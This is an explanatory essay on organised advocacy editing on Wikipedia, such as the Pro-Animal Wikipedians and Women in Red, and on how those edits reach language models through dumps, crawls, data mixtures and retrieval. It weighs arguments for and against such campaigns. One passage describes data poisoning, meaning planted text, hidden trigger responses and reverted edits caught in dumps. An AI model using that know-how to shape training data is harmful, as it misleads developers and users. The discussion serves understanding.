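# Rule-following advocacy on Wikipedia and its effect on what AI models learn

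## How a Wikipedia edit reaches a language model

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain in more than 300 languages. Anyone can edit most of its articles, and its licence lets anyone copy and reuse the text. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting what comes next. Developers train them on very large collections of documents that usually include Wikipedia, so a change to an article can reach chatbot users who never open the article.

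Some advocacy groups have taken an interest in this. Pro-Animal Wikipedians is a volunteer-run organisation whose members add factual, sourced passages on animal welfare to existing articles, including those on McDonald's, the African Development Bank and the American politician Dianne Feinstein. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck counted 125 such edits in *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia* (2026) and presented the method as a low-cost way for advocacy organisations to influence AI systems.

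Some people consider it fair persuasion to add true, sourced material to a public encyclopedia. Others think organised editing distorts a shared source even if every sentence is accurate. Still others focus on the AI developers rather than the editors, because developers choose what to train on and how much weight to give it. All of these views depend on assumptions about how an edit reaches a model and what Wikipedia's rules permit.

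### From the article to a dataset

Suppose a supporter of an animal charity adds two sentences to the Wikipedia article on a supermarket chain: in 2016 the company pledged to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, and in 2025 it reported that 70 percent of its eggs were cage-free. A newspaper story supports the first sentence, and the company's annual report supports the second.

On most articles, the passage goes live as soon as the editor saves it. Other volunteers then review recent changes, with some help from software. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) describes ORES, a service that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, has used since 2015 to flag doubtful edits. ORES makes no edits itself. Volunteers decide whether to leave the egg passage alone, shorten it, move it or revert it, which means restoring the earlier version. If editors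 disagree, they discuss the passage on the article's public talk page and try to reach a consensus.

If the passage survives, it can leave the site in a dump, a downloadable snapshot of Wikipedia's content. The Foundation has published dumps since at least 2005, according to *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024). Dumps contain redirect pages and the markup that editors type, which researchers remove to get something closer to ordinary prose. Many instead use a ready-made version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Johnson and colleagues counted over 100,000 downloads of that version in August 2024. This kind of cleaning usually removes the footnotes as well. The egg passage is then left as two sentences, without the newspaper citation, the name of the account that added them or any argument from the talk page.

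A dump records each article as it stood at one moment, so a passage deleted the day before is missing, and one added the day after won't appear until the next dump.

The passage can also leave Wikipedia through a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes very large crawls for anyone to use. A crawl may pick up the Wikipedia article, sites that mirror Wikipedia, and news stories or blog posts whose writers took the egg pledge from the article. Most of the web is poor training material, so developers discard spam, menus and pages in unwanted languages, remove near-duplicates, and often score the remaining pages for quality with a small automatic classifier. Deduplication may delete the mirror copies of the egg passage but leave a blog post that paraphrases it. The leading companies mostly don't publish their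 exact methods.

The remaining text goes into the data mixture, which is the list of sources used in training and the proportion in which each is sampled. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a model processes as single units. If a training run processes $T$ tokens in total, and a source of $n$ tokens makes up a proportion $w$ of them, the run passes over each document in the source about $wT/n$ times. A developer who considers a source especially good can upweight it by raising $w$ above what its size alone would give. Johnson and colleagues note that developers often upweight English Wikipedia.

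### From the dataset to an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the whole collection. Given the words "the company pledged to sell only cage-free", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software takes the probability $p$ of the actual next token, here "eggs", and computes a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty is close to zero if $p$ is nearly 1 and about 4.6 if $p$ is 0.01. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this across the entire mixture.

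Training on the egg passage makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, which mix with those from every other document about the chain, eggs or corporate promises. The pretrained model therefore has no separate record of the supermarket. It can reproduce text that recurs often in its training data almost word for word, but a fact that appeared once may leave little detectable trace.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant and shapes how it answers. Developers train the model on examples that pair an input with a desired output, and on ratings of its own replies. Wikipedia can enter again at this stage. Researchers have built question-and-answer sets from its articles, the best known of which is SQuAD, and Johnson and colleagues describe a project that used article titles as inputs and the cleaned article text as the expected output. Post-training also affects whether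 the assistant brings up animal welfare unprompted, how it handles a contested subject, and when it admits ignorance, so two assistants with the same pretraining could treat the egg pledge quite differently.

When a user asks about the chain's egg policy, the model generates a reply token by token from its weights. The reply may describe the pledge correctly, give the wrong date, or omit the pledge entirely. Months can pass between the edit and the release of a model trained on it, and a later correction on Wikipedia does not change a model that has already been trained.

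Retrieval is much quicker because it doesn't require retraining the model. When a user asks a question, many assistants turn it into a web search, fetch some pages and add their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then uses that input to write its answer, often with a link. If the system fetches the supermarket's article, the egg passage can reach a user on the day the editor saves it. After another editor removes the passage, it disappears from the model's input as soon as the system fetches a fresh copy.

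Citation Needed, a small experimental tool from the Wikimedia Foundation that the University of Edinburgh also describes, lets a reader select a sentence on any web page. It then finds relevant Wikipedia articles and has ChatGPT judge whether their content supports the sentence. The tool would find support for a news site's remark about the pledge with the egg passage in place, but might not if the passage were removed, even though the model had not changed.

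### The rules on content

Whichever route the passage takes to a language model, it has to stay on Wikipedia long enough for somebody to copy it. Volunteers write the rules that govern whether it stays, and they have produced dozens of policies across more than two hundred language editions, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025). The rules described below are those of the English edition, mostly as worded in April 2024.

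The oldest rule is neutral point of view, which editors wrote in February 2001 (Risker, 2026, *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*). In June 2026 a working group proposed a short version for every language edition, under which editors cannot override neutrality even by consensus. According to Risker, the English policy already contains everything in the proposal. The English policy forbids editors to take sides, state opinions as facts or use loaded language. For example, an editor may not write "The chain treats its hens cruelly", but may write "The charity criticised the chain's treatment of hens" if reliable publications reported the criticism. Editors may hold strong views and cite partisan sources. They should not delete a sourced passage merely because it seems biased, since the usual remedy is to reword it or add material from other sources.

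Due weight is the part of neutrality that bears most on campaigns. An article must give each viewpoint or aspect space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity among editors or the public. A passage can be true, impartial in tone and well sourced and still break this rule if it makes a minor episode look like a major one. Two sentences on eggs in a long article about a supermarket would probably raise no objection, but five paragraphs might, unless books and newspaper articles about the company cover eggs in similar proportion. The rule supplies no formula for how much space is right. It also favours adding material that reliable sources have covered at length but the article omits.

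Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors add a fact only if a reliable source has already published it, even if they are certain it is true. Whoever adds or restores the material must supply that source. Good sources are independent and have a reputation for checking facts. A charity's press release about a supermarket would be a weak source because the policy classes press releases as self-published, but the supermarket's own website can support a plain statement of what it pledged. A companion rule bars original research. An editor could not combine the 2016 pledge with the 2025 figure and write that the company "broke its promise" unless a source had drawn that conclusion, and a strict reviewer might object even to placing the sentences about the pledge and the figure side by side.

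Once an editor has cited a source for a passage in good faith, anyone who removes the passage must name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source or undue emphasis. But editors may still leave out verifiable material if they agree that it does not improve the article, and those who want to include disputed content must gain consensus for it.

### The rules on conduct

Other rules concern who is editing and on whose behalf. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, a conflict arises from an outside role or relationship that could undermine an editor's duty to the encyclopedia. Convictions alone do not create one, so a vegetarian may edit articles about meat. The guideline does cover an employee of the charity campaigning against the supermarket, because it applies to people who write on behalf of an opponent of the article's subject. It adds that editors involved with campaigns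 in the same area "may have a conflict of interest", which leaves the status of unpaid supporters largely unclear. Editors with a conflict should disclose it and propose changes on the talk page, where others can check them. The guideline strongly discourages them from editing the article directly but does not ban it.

The rules are stricter for anyone who receives money, goods or services for editing. These editors have to name their paymaster and the client they are working for, and declare any other connection that bears on the edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use require this disclosure, and so does the English Wikipedia's own policy.

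Wikipedia's discussions are supposed to be decided by arguments based on policy, but an editor who commented on Risker's article under the name ToBeFree complained that consensus-building "often ends up as a vote". When that happens, the side that brings the most people has an advantage. The rule against canvassing is meant to prevent this by forbidding editors from notifying selected people in order to sway the outcome. Editors may still announce a discussion if the notice is open, neutrally worded, modest in scale and not addressed only to one side.

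Meatpuppetry means recruiting other people to Wikipedia to support one side of a dispute. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, which is mainly about people misusing several accounts, also prohibits recruiting anyone, on the site or elsewhere, "in order to influence decisions on Wikipedia". Editors may give little weight to newcomers who all voice the same opinion. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on serious disputes, decided in 2005 that editors may treat similar accounts as one person when nobody can tell whether one person runs them all. Members of an organisation may not share an account. The policy does not forbid teaching people to edit, which is normal on Wikipedia. How far a group with a cause can go with such teaching depends on what counts as a "decision", and readers of the Brazilek summary disagreed about that.

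Under Wikipedia's "assume good faith" guideline, however, editors should presume that others are trying to help and should not allege malice without specific evidence. The presumption no longer applies when there is obvious evidence against it. It also covers people more than their text, so a reviewer can assume that the newcomer who added the egg passage meant well and still delete the passage. Repeated violations lead to sanctions regardless of motive.

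### What a rule-following campaign is

A rule-following campaign is organised editing for a cause in which each edit is true, has a source and complies with the site's rules. The cause can be anything, and the editors can be volunteers or paid staff who disclose their position. Because the definition applies to each edit separately, it doesn't settle whether a hundred such edits, all on the same aspect of a hundred different companies, have a combined effect that no single edit reveals.

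The Wikipedia essay *Avoid the word "vandal"* quotes the vandalism policy, which covers editing "deliberately intended to obstruct or defeat the project's purpose" and excludes any good-faith effort to improve the encyclopedia, even a misguided one. The essay points out that this definition doesn't mention edits that push a point of view. An overly long egg passage would break the rule on due weight without being vandalism.

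Undisclosed paid editing breaks Wikipedia's rules even when every sentence is accurate, because the violation is the concealment. Disclosure on Wikipedia may not satisfy the law, however. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline cites a 2012 Munich court ruling that a company's edits are covert advertising if they aim to influence customers. The court reasoned that readers can't be expected to search user and talk pages for an editor's affiliations.

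Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change a model's behaviour. Attackers typically want something the developer would reject, such as a false answer or a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and their text need not be true or survive review. A malicious edit that volunteers revert within minutes can still enter a Wikipedia dump if the snapshot is taken before the revert. Rule-following campaigners may also hope to change what chatbots answer, but their text is accurate, its source is open to inspection, and it stays in the article only as long as other editors let it.

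## The view that sourced, rule-following campaigns are fair persuasion

Defenders of rule-following campaigns can accept that the editors aren't neutral. In their view, an advocate persuades fairly by adding a documented fact to a public encyclopedia, where anyone can check or remove it. They see no reason to judge the edit more harshly because a language model will also learn from it.

### The Pro-Animal Wikipedians

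The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a useful case because their supporters have written down what they hope to achieve. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) describes the group as a loose coalition of editors. Gnauck is a member, and Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research organisation that studies how AI systems reason about animals.

The group made 125 edits across 115 pages, mostly on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. One passage records that a restaurant's parent company promised to phase out eggs from caged hens, and that an animal welfare organisation later criticised its slow progress. Another reports that activists criticised a development bank for financing intensive animal farming. Some passages on politicians are only brief statements of position.

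Brazilek and colleagues compare this work with lobbying, public campaigns and corporate outreach, and call it potentially "one of the cheapest and most scalable interventions" open to animal advocates. They think a small volunteer group could make several hundred well-placed edits. Editors need time, but no money, technical training or access to a model. A passage that stays in an article also reaches each later model whose developers train on a fresh copy of Wikipedia. Whether the edits are worth the effort depends on whether they change a model's answers, which the paper's experiments on small models address only in part.

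The campaign's defenders don't rest their case for its legitimacy on the size of its effect. They argue that it differs from data poisoning because the edits are factual, comply with Wikipedia's policies and have survived ordinary review by other editors. They also say openly that the edits "deliberately foreground animal welfare", and they see no conflict between this and their claim that the edits are legitimate. Wikipedia's rules govern what editors write and which sources support it, but leave them free to choose subjects they care about.

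In *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, the animal advocacy organisation Anima International notes that AI companies have become selective about training data, so advocates have to offer text that a researcher at one of those companies would actively want to use. Wikipedia is valuable to the companies because it is hard to manipulate. To survive there, an edit must be factual, well supported, relevant and neutral in tone. If that is right, advocates who work through Wikipedia are not evading the developers' scrutiny, because the developers chose the source for its standards.

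Anima also warns that advocates would fail if they flooded Wikipedia with small edits about animal ethics across many pages, and recommends enriching the pages directly tied to animal welfare instead. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians' record looks closer to the approach Anima warns against, since they made 125 edits on 115 pages, about one per page, and many of those pages are mainly about other subjects. Either Anima is too pessimistic about what other editors will accept, or 125 edits are too few to count as a flood.

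### The argument from existing gaps

The case for editing Wikipedia on behalf of a cause predates the interest in chatbots. In *Wikipedia editing is important, tractable, and neglected*, imp4rtial and Stafforini (2021) argued that many people read and trust Wikipedia, although many of its specialised articles are incomplete, outdated or badly written. They advised altruists to learn the site's rules first and respect them, and to choose articles with many readers, important subjects or influential audiences.

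This advice rests on the observation that every article already reflects who chose to write it. About 0.1 percent of editors contribute nearly half of Wikipedia's value, measured by words read, according to *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion*. *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* collects estimates that 85 to 90 percent of editors identify as male. Ford and Wajcman, in *'Anyone can edit', not everyone does*, connect the gender gap to the site's infrastructure as well as to who volunteers. Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first year, says in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* that the most popular articles are thorough but second-tier ones don't consistently get much attention. She routinely repairs articles that play down negative information or flatter their subject.

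Existing articles already reflect the interests of the people who wrote them, so a campaign does not disturb a neutral starting point. The writers of an article on a supermarket chain might cover its founding, revenue and store formats but leave out hen welfare because they were interested in the history of retail, or perhaps in the chain's reputation. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the existing text as the standard of balance. It doesn't establish that a particular campaign improves the balance, because new volunteers can replace one slant with another. To establish that, a defender of the campaign has to show that reliable sources give the missing subject more attention than the article does.

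Defenders add that leaving out a documented fact is also a choice. If several newspapers have reported that the chain missed its egg pledge and the article doesn't mention it, readers learn less than the published record offers, whether or not anyone intended that. One person who defended the Pro-Animal Wikipedians online pointed to the article on Assured Food Standards, the body behind Britain's Red Tractor label, which documents abuse of animals on certified farms. This person didn't know whether the group had written any of it, but thought the article would be less representative without it.

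### Selection and due weight

The obvious objection is that a selection of true statements can still mislead. An article could accurately report every promise about eggs that a company broke and omit every one it kept. Brazilek and colleagues have to take this objection seriously because the effect they hope for works partly through emphasis, which can mislead a model as well as inform it. They write that models trained on Wikipedia learn "associations, framings, and the relative salience of topics", so a model links a restaurant brand with animal welfare controversies if the brand's Wikipedia article has a section on them.

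The campaign's defenders reply that Wikipedia's due weight rule already covers this, because it lets another editor shorten an oversized passage on eggs or add the promises that the company kept. An advocate who follows the rules can choose which fact to offer but has accepted not having the final say over how much space it gets.

This seems to be a good reply for an article that several people watch. Gustafson says that in practice, when somebody disputes a passage, the due weight policy leads editors to look for more and better sources, and the article gets stronger. But that process starts with a dispute. On the lightly watched articles she describes, a passage can survive because nobody has checked whether it gets due weight, so its survival alone is weak evidence that it does.

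For one experiment, Brazilek and colleagues needed articles with both a distinct animal welfare section and a similarly long section on another topic. Only 31 of the 115 pages qualified. In some of the others, the group's edit made up most of the article's content. That could be entirely proper in an article about an animal welfare committee but hard to defend in one about a supermarket. Brazilek and colleagues don't say which articles these were.

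### Open edits and open opposition

Defenders also stress that much of the process is visible. Wikipedia's page histories show what changed, when, and which account changed it. Gustafson points out that editors can check one another's contributions for signs of bias. Most other forms of advocacy, such as a lobbyist's lunch with an official, leave a less complete record.

However, an article's edit history shows which account made a change, but not necessarily that the change was part of a campaign. A reviewer who sees one sourced sentence about eggs has little reason to look for 124 similar edits elsewhere. Brazilek and colleagues worked from records that the group supplied, replaced company names with labels such as "Supermarket D", and offer the dataset on request. WikiProjects, pages where Wikipedia editors interested in a subject coordinate their work, provide a more open model. WikiProject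 Effective Altruism lists the articles it follows, including those on animal charities, with links to their histories. It also warns members that Wikipedia doesn't consider material self-published by the movement reliable. A campaign that listed its edits in this way would have a much stronger claim to openness.

Any editor can reverse an edit in seconds, but that doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Someone who thinks an article is unfair to a chain can also add sourced material about its welfare improvements. The two sides aren't quite equally free to edit, since the conflict of interest guideline restricts the chain's employees more than a charity's unpaid supporters. A defender of such campaigns could answer that large companies have their own publicists and websites, and that the flattering articles Gustafson repairs suggest they also have supporters on Wikipedia.

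Editors may also organise for causes that most other editors dislike. In 2026 Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had tried to recruit his followers to help change its rules on how to represent viewpoints, religions and political parties. According to Gustafson, Sanger's offences were canvassing outside the site and not being there to build an encyclopedia. Drafting a WikiProject on "intellectual diversity" was not in itself a reason for a ban.

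Defenders therefore conclude that a rule-following campaign is better than silence. They compare an article that omits the egg pledge with one that includes it and remains open to challenge, because nobody is writing a perfectly balanced article. The argument works if the passage is proportionate as well as true. It is also hard for critics to object to organised editing in general, because that objection would apply to several programmes that few people want to stop.

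### Women in Red

Women in Red is a WikiProject whose members write biographies of women. It is named after the red links that mark missing articles. The project's Wikipedia page dates its founding to July 2015, at a Wikipedia conference in Mexico City. About 15.5 percent of biographies on the English Wikipedia were then about women, according to Smith in *Celebrating a Milestone*, and the share passed 20 percent in December 2024, with 408,183 biographies out of 2,040,570. By June 2026 the project counted 20.38 percent of 2,135,812. These figures suggest that roughly 28 percent of the biographies added in between were about women, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable.

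These totals don't separate the project's work from everyone else's. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar that comes closer to doing so. The researchers listed 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading American research universities and checked who had a Wikipedia biography. Until 2018, the women were significantly less likely to have one. The trend reversed in 2022, and by 2024 women were 25 percent more likely than men to have one. Editors affiliated with Women in Red had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015.

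An organised group of volunteers can shift Wikipedia's coverage a long way, even past parity. Among the biologists with biographies, the women had fewer publications and citations and shorter careers than the men, which suggested to the researchers that men needed a stronger research record to get an article. Women's biographies also tended to be longer than those of men with the same h-index, a measure of how often other scholars cite a researcher's papers. Each biography could still follow the rules and deserve its place even if the total overshot parity, and Wikipedia has no rule that says when a campaign has closed its gap. Supporters can point out that only a fifth of all biographies are about women, so whether the project has gone too far depends on which group of people one counts.

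The project's supporters also have evidence that ordinary review is not even-handed. According to Numlock Sunday's *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*, women were the subjects of 16.93 percent of biographies in April 2017 but 41 percent of those that editors nominated for deletion. Nominated articles aren't always deleted, and closer scrutiny of new articles may explain some of the difference, but an editor working alone might well have given up after a nomination.

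### Medical articles

Organised medical editing attracts even less objection. WikiProject Medicine began in 2004 and had more than 200 listed participants by 2010, many of them doctors, nurses and medical students. They wrote their own guides to style and sources. Teachers have since built courses around the same work. *Why Medical Schools Should Embrace Wikipedia* reports on a course for final-year students at one school between 2013 and 2015. The 43 students each worked on a different article. Together they made 1,528 edits and added about 494,000 bytes of content (a byte is roughly one character). They also replaced weak sources with better ones and added a net 274 references.

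The organisers of these programmes also want an audience. For *Improving the Quality of Consumer Health Information on Wikipedia* (2019), Weiner, Horbacewicz and colleagues ran editing events for physical therapy students and set out to track how long the edits lasted and how many people viewed the pages. The courses also don't usually have a stricter check than Wikipedia's own. *Integrating Wikipedia editing into health professions education*, a review of such courses, found only one in which an instructor or expert verified and corrected the final article.

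### A difference in kind or in topic

Like these programmes, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians recruit or train people who share a purpose, choose subjects to suit it and hope to reach many readers. Interest in AI also extends beyond animal advocates. Langrock and González-Bailón (2022), who evaluated two feminist editing campaigns in *Gender Divide in Wikipedia*, noted that the encyclopedia's gender bias can spread when developers train machine-learning tools on its content. Bobby Shabangu, a trustee of the Wikimedia Foundation, has welcomed the prospect that African communities "will define what knowledge enters the global AI ecosystem", as The Standard reported in *How African volunteers are helping shape AI through Wikipedia*.

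The groups do edit in different ways. A new biography of a biologist has little effect on the balance of other articles, so the main question is whether she merits an article. The medical students made about 36 edits each to a single article and were responsible for its overall quality. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians typically make one edit about one aspect of an article's subject, and due weight matters most for this kind of edit. They could narrow the difference by taking on a supermarket's whole article, as the medical students did with theirs, and adding what the sources report in the company's favour along with the missed egg pledge.

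## The view that organised campaigns distort a shared source

Critics of organised editing can object to the combined effect of the edits even if every sentence a campaign adds is true, well sourced and proportionate in its own article. If groups with a cause keep adding material, coverage across the encyclopedia tilts towards whoever is best organised.

Suppose that newspaper stories about supermarkets cover the treatment of hens and the pay of warehouse workers about equally. Under the due weight rule, reasonable editors might accept anything from zero to three sentences on either subject in an article about one chain. An animal group then brings the articles on a hundred chains up to three sentences each about hens. Nobody does the same for warehouse pay, which gets one sentence per article on average. Each article is still within the acceptable range, but together they contain 300 sentences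 on hens and 100 on pay. Anyone who read them all, and any model trained on them, would learn a skewed version of what the press has reported.

As defenders can point out, the animal group didn't cause the shortage of sentences about pay, but the coverage is still lopsided. The critics' claim therefore makes sense in principle, though it is harder to tell how much of this happens in practice.

### Reviewers see one edit at a time

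Wikipedia's volunteers, and much of the software that helps them, mostly judge edits one at a time. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied the pages of US politicians during the 2024 election, partly by estimating how likely other editors were to revert each edit. The number of edits and the estimated risk of a revert both rose around major events. A sourced sentence about an egg pledge, added to a quiet article in an ordinary week, would probably be rated low risk, and so would each of a hundred similar sentences on other pages.

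Quiet articles also have fewer people watching them. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed a volunteer who had led an effort to remove climate change denial from many language editions. The volunteer thought that Wikipedia's defences were good but needed many editors, and that the less visible articles on the English edition had too few.

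However, the information needed to find a pattern is public, because anyone can list every edit that an account has made. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used these records for *Editing for Hate* (2025), its investigation of articles about Israel. Its analysts looked for accounts that edited the same pages soon after one another. That method would probably miss the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, who rarely edited the same page. To find them, someone would have to search by subject. The critics therefore have a strong case here, at least for thinly spread campaigns that don't list their own edits.

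### Unequal organisation

A cause does well on Wikipedia if its supporters have spare time, patience with the rules and some skill at writing. Many animal advocates fit this description, while the warehouse workers at a regional supermarket chain may include nobody who does. Money also helps, even without paid editing, because a charity with researchers and a press officer can get its findings into newspapers, which Wikipedia's editors accept as reliable sources. Wikipedia's due weight policy gives views space in proportion to their coverage in such sources, so a well-funded cause that gains an advantage in the press can gain one on Wikipedia as well.

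But money may buy less influence on Wikipedia than elsewhere. Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group, counted 17 organised efforts since 2001 to make Wikipedia more favourable to Israel. In *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (2026), it concluded that they had achieved little because of the site's editorial controls and reliance on scholarship. The group likes Wikipedia's current coverage and so has a motive to praise it, but it has little to gain from playing down the success of an attack it is warning about.

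Persistence may matter more than money. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* reports that one account made 543 edits to the article on Zionism, the second-highest total in its 24-year history. Adelson (2026) reports in *The October 7 massacre, Hamas and the Bibas family*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, that the account added about 193,000 characters and removed about 188,000. The article's length hardly changed, but much of its content did. Someone with an hour a week to spare could not keep up with that, even with better sources.

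### The capture of the Croatian Wikipedia

A small, determined group can take control of a whole language edition. From about 2011 to 2020, a few administrators, volunteers who can block other accounts, controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right versions of history. Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime ran a camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War, which the English, German, French and Spanish editions all call a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article called it a collection and labour camp between 2017 and 2020.

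Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian can largely read one another's languages, and they have four Wikipedias between them, including a joint Serbo-Croatian edition. Kharazian and colleagues wanted to know why only the Croatian edition was captured. In 2022 they interviewed 15 people, mostly editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and volunteers who work across languages, and concluded that capture required three conditions together.

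An edition needed an audience that made it worth capturing. The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about four million devices a month, compared with two million for the joint edition and one million for the Bosnian edition, and their readers were more receptive to nationalist stories than the joint edition's readers.

It also had to be closed to newcomers. A founder of the Serbian edition made people administrators if they stayed for a month, and after two months let them appoint others. On the Croatian edition, the founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and for a time one successor was practically the only active person who could appoint administrators.

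The edition also had to run on personal ties instead of written rules. The Croatian edition had no documented policy on blocking and no stated procedure for removing an administrator, and the ruling group settled matters in private chats on Discord and Telegram. The Serbian edition had rules on both blocking and removal, and a local Wikimedia association that brought in outside scrutiny.

English Wikipedia is surely worth capturing, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions, because it has detailed rules on blocking and on removing administrators, and far more editors. One interviewee, an elected volunteer with powers across all the editions, thought private cliques posed little risk there because the existing power structures are hard to subvert. Fifteen interviews can't establish which condition mattered most. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million against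 4.9 million, so it has more potential editors. Even so, the explanation is plausible, and it makes a takeover of the English edition look unlikely.

A rule-following campaign doesn't need to take over an edition, though. The Croatian administrators had to control enforcement because they were breaking the rules, whereas someone who adds accurate sentences about eggs doesn't need to block anybody. The Croatian case raises a smaller worry for English Wikipedia, about subjects that only one organised group watches. The Serbian edition's history also supports recruiting new editors, as long as they don't all agree. One of its editors estimated that it was split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, and another thought the mixture had kept disputes from escalating.

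### The Anti-Defamation League's reports

The ADL has made a detailed case that organised editors slanted the English Wikipedia. It also advocates for Israel, so it is a party to the dispute. In 2024 Wikipedia's editors voted to treat it as "generally unreliable" on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to Jewish News' *ADL faces Wikipedia ban over reliability concerns on Israel and anti-semitism*. The ADL accuses the organised editors of breaking the rules, so its reports are relevant to rule-following campaigns mainly as evidence of what Wikipedia's review process misses.

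For its 2025 report, the ADL selected 30 editors who had edited pages about Israel, Jews or the Palestinians within a short time of one another. It compared them with three other groups of 30 busy editors. In one year the selected editors mentioned one another in 1,012 talk page messages, compared with 234 for the most active editors of the article on the Israel-Hamas war and six for a random sample of Wikipedia's most active editors. Over ten years the selected editors made 71,855 edits within an hour of one another on the same page, compared with 45,925 for the war article's editors. However, the ADL had chosen them for editing close together, which partly explains this last result. People who work on the same contested articles for years will also talk to one another often without any secret plan.

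The Wikimedia Foundation said the report reached "troubling and flawed conclusions" and that the ADL had not asked it for context (Jewish Insider, 2025). Shira Klein, whose scholarship on Wikipedia's Holocaust articles the ADL had cited, also objected. In The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?*, she traced one of the ADL's examples, the deletion of a line about Palestinian groups that seek Israel's destruction. Other editors had reworded and restored the line two days later. She argued that to prove bias, the ADL would have to show that articles regularly depart from broad scholarly opinion. Her co-author, Jan Grabowski, disagreed in a letter to The Forward, writing that their own research had found that a small group of ideologically driven senior editors was enough to distort a topic.

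The ADL returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Damage Done*. By then Wikipedia had banned six editors from the topic and three from the whole site, but the ADL complained that nobody had systematically reviewed their edits. Its researchers examined one banned editor's work on six prominent articles, including those on Hamas, Zionism and the Gaza war. Of the 382 edits they could check, 346, or 91 percent, remained in August 2026. As Adelson points out, that does not establish that the edits were wrong. The figure also means little without the survival rate of edits by similar editors whom Wikipedia never banned.

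In one of the more troubling examples, the same editor cut about 24,400 characters from the article on the Gaza war in November 2023, including forensic evidence of atrocities on October 7 and evidence of sexual violence. That evidence has not returned to the article, according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026). A rule-following campaign adds material rather than deleting it, but its edits can also stay in place for years if nobody checks them.

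The ADL also identified 19 accounts that were still active, 11 of them new to its investigation. Those 11 accounts had made the latest edit on about 60% of 229 articles. The ADL treats the latest edit as effectively the page's current text, but this is a weak assumption because that edit may have changed only punctuation.

The ADL's accusation about editing technique is the one closest to the critics' argument. The ADL says that the coordination it had measured fell by about 95 percent after its first report, and that editors now use subtler methods that are easier to defend under the rules. It says they hedge factual claims, undo other people's changes and rebuild articles so slowly that no single edit attracts attention. If this is right, small edits are adding up to a slant. The accusation is also very hard to disprove, because an honest editor would make the same kind of small, defensible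 edits.

Tech for Palestine replied that it had examined the claims in both reports and found none of them valid. It added that the ADL had not identified a single false fact. This would not persuade critics of organised editing, because they object to which facts are selected. Klein's standard is better than counting edits because it compares the articles with the scholarship.

### What a chatbot's user can't see

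Readers who doubt a Wikipedia article can check its talk page. The one for the Zionism article contains a long argument about the introduction, which describes the movement as achieving its goal through colonisation. According to Adelson, a one-year freeze on discussing part of the wording began in February 2025, and the main text was still in place after it ended. Someone who asks a chatbot what Zionism is might get a version of the same sentences with no sign that they were disputed. The Yeshiva World reports that the ADL wants AI developers to disclose when an answer relies on Wikipedia.

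The difference between a person reading the article and a model trained on it is probably smaller than it looks, since most people never open the talk page either. Careful wording can also reach the model intact. "The charity criticised the chain" still names the critic after a developer has removed the footnotes. Assistants that search the web often link to the article they used.

Obscure pages can matter more in training a model than they do to human readers. Three days after the October 7 attack, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses into a separate article called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting nearly a million views a day and the new one only thousands, so most readers no longer saw the material. A model trained on a full Wikipedia dump would still process both articles. Similarly, a passage about hens on a rarely visited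 page can count for as much in training as one on a popular page, leaving aside any copies elsewhere on the web. Few people are likely to be checking the rarely visited page, which strengthens the critics' complaint about review.

### Rival campaigns

If advocates can influence chatbots through Wikipedia, their opponents have a reason to try too. Both sides of the dispute over Israel now talk openly about AI. In 2025 the ADL urged search engines and the makers of language models to give less priority to Wikipedia's content on Jews, Israel and the Middle East conflict. Tech for Palestine says such pressure aims to make the answers of ChatGPT and similar systems more favourable to Israel.

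Each also accuses the other of organised editing. The ADL says Tech for Palestine appears to have recruited volunteers to rewrite articles. In its report *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), Tech for Palestine replies that the ADL's own data contain only 260 such edits over eight months, and that the ADL made 261 in an editing campaign of its own in 2021.

Much of the harm falls on ordinary volunteers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, planned to "identify and target" Wikipedia editors, according to The Forward. The ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to verify the identities of people who edit sensitive subjects and to end anonymous editing. Tech for Palestine says that some editors received death threats after others exposed their identities. If editors of other subjects came under similar pressure, those with no cause to promote might well leave first, because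 they have the least reason to put up with it.

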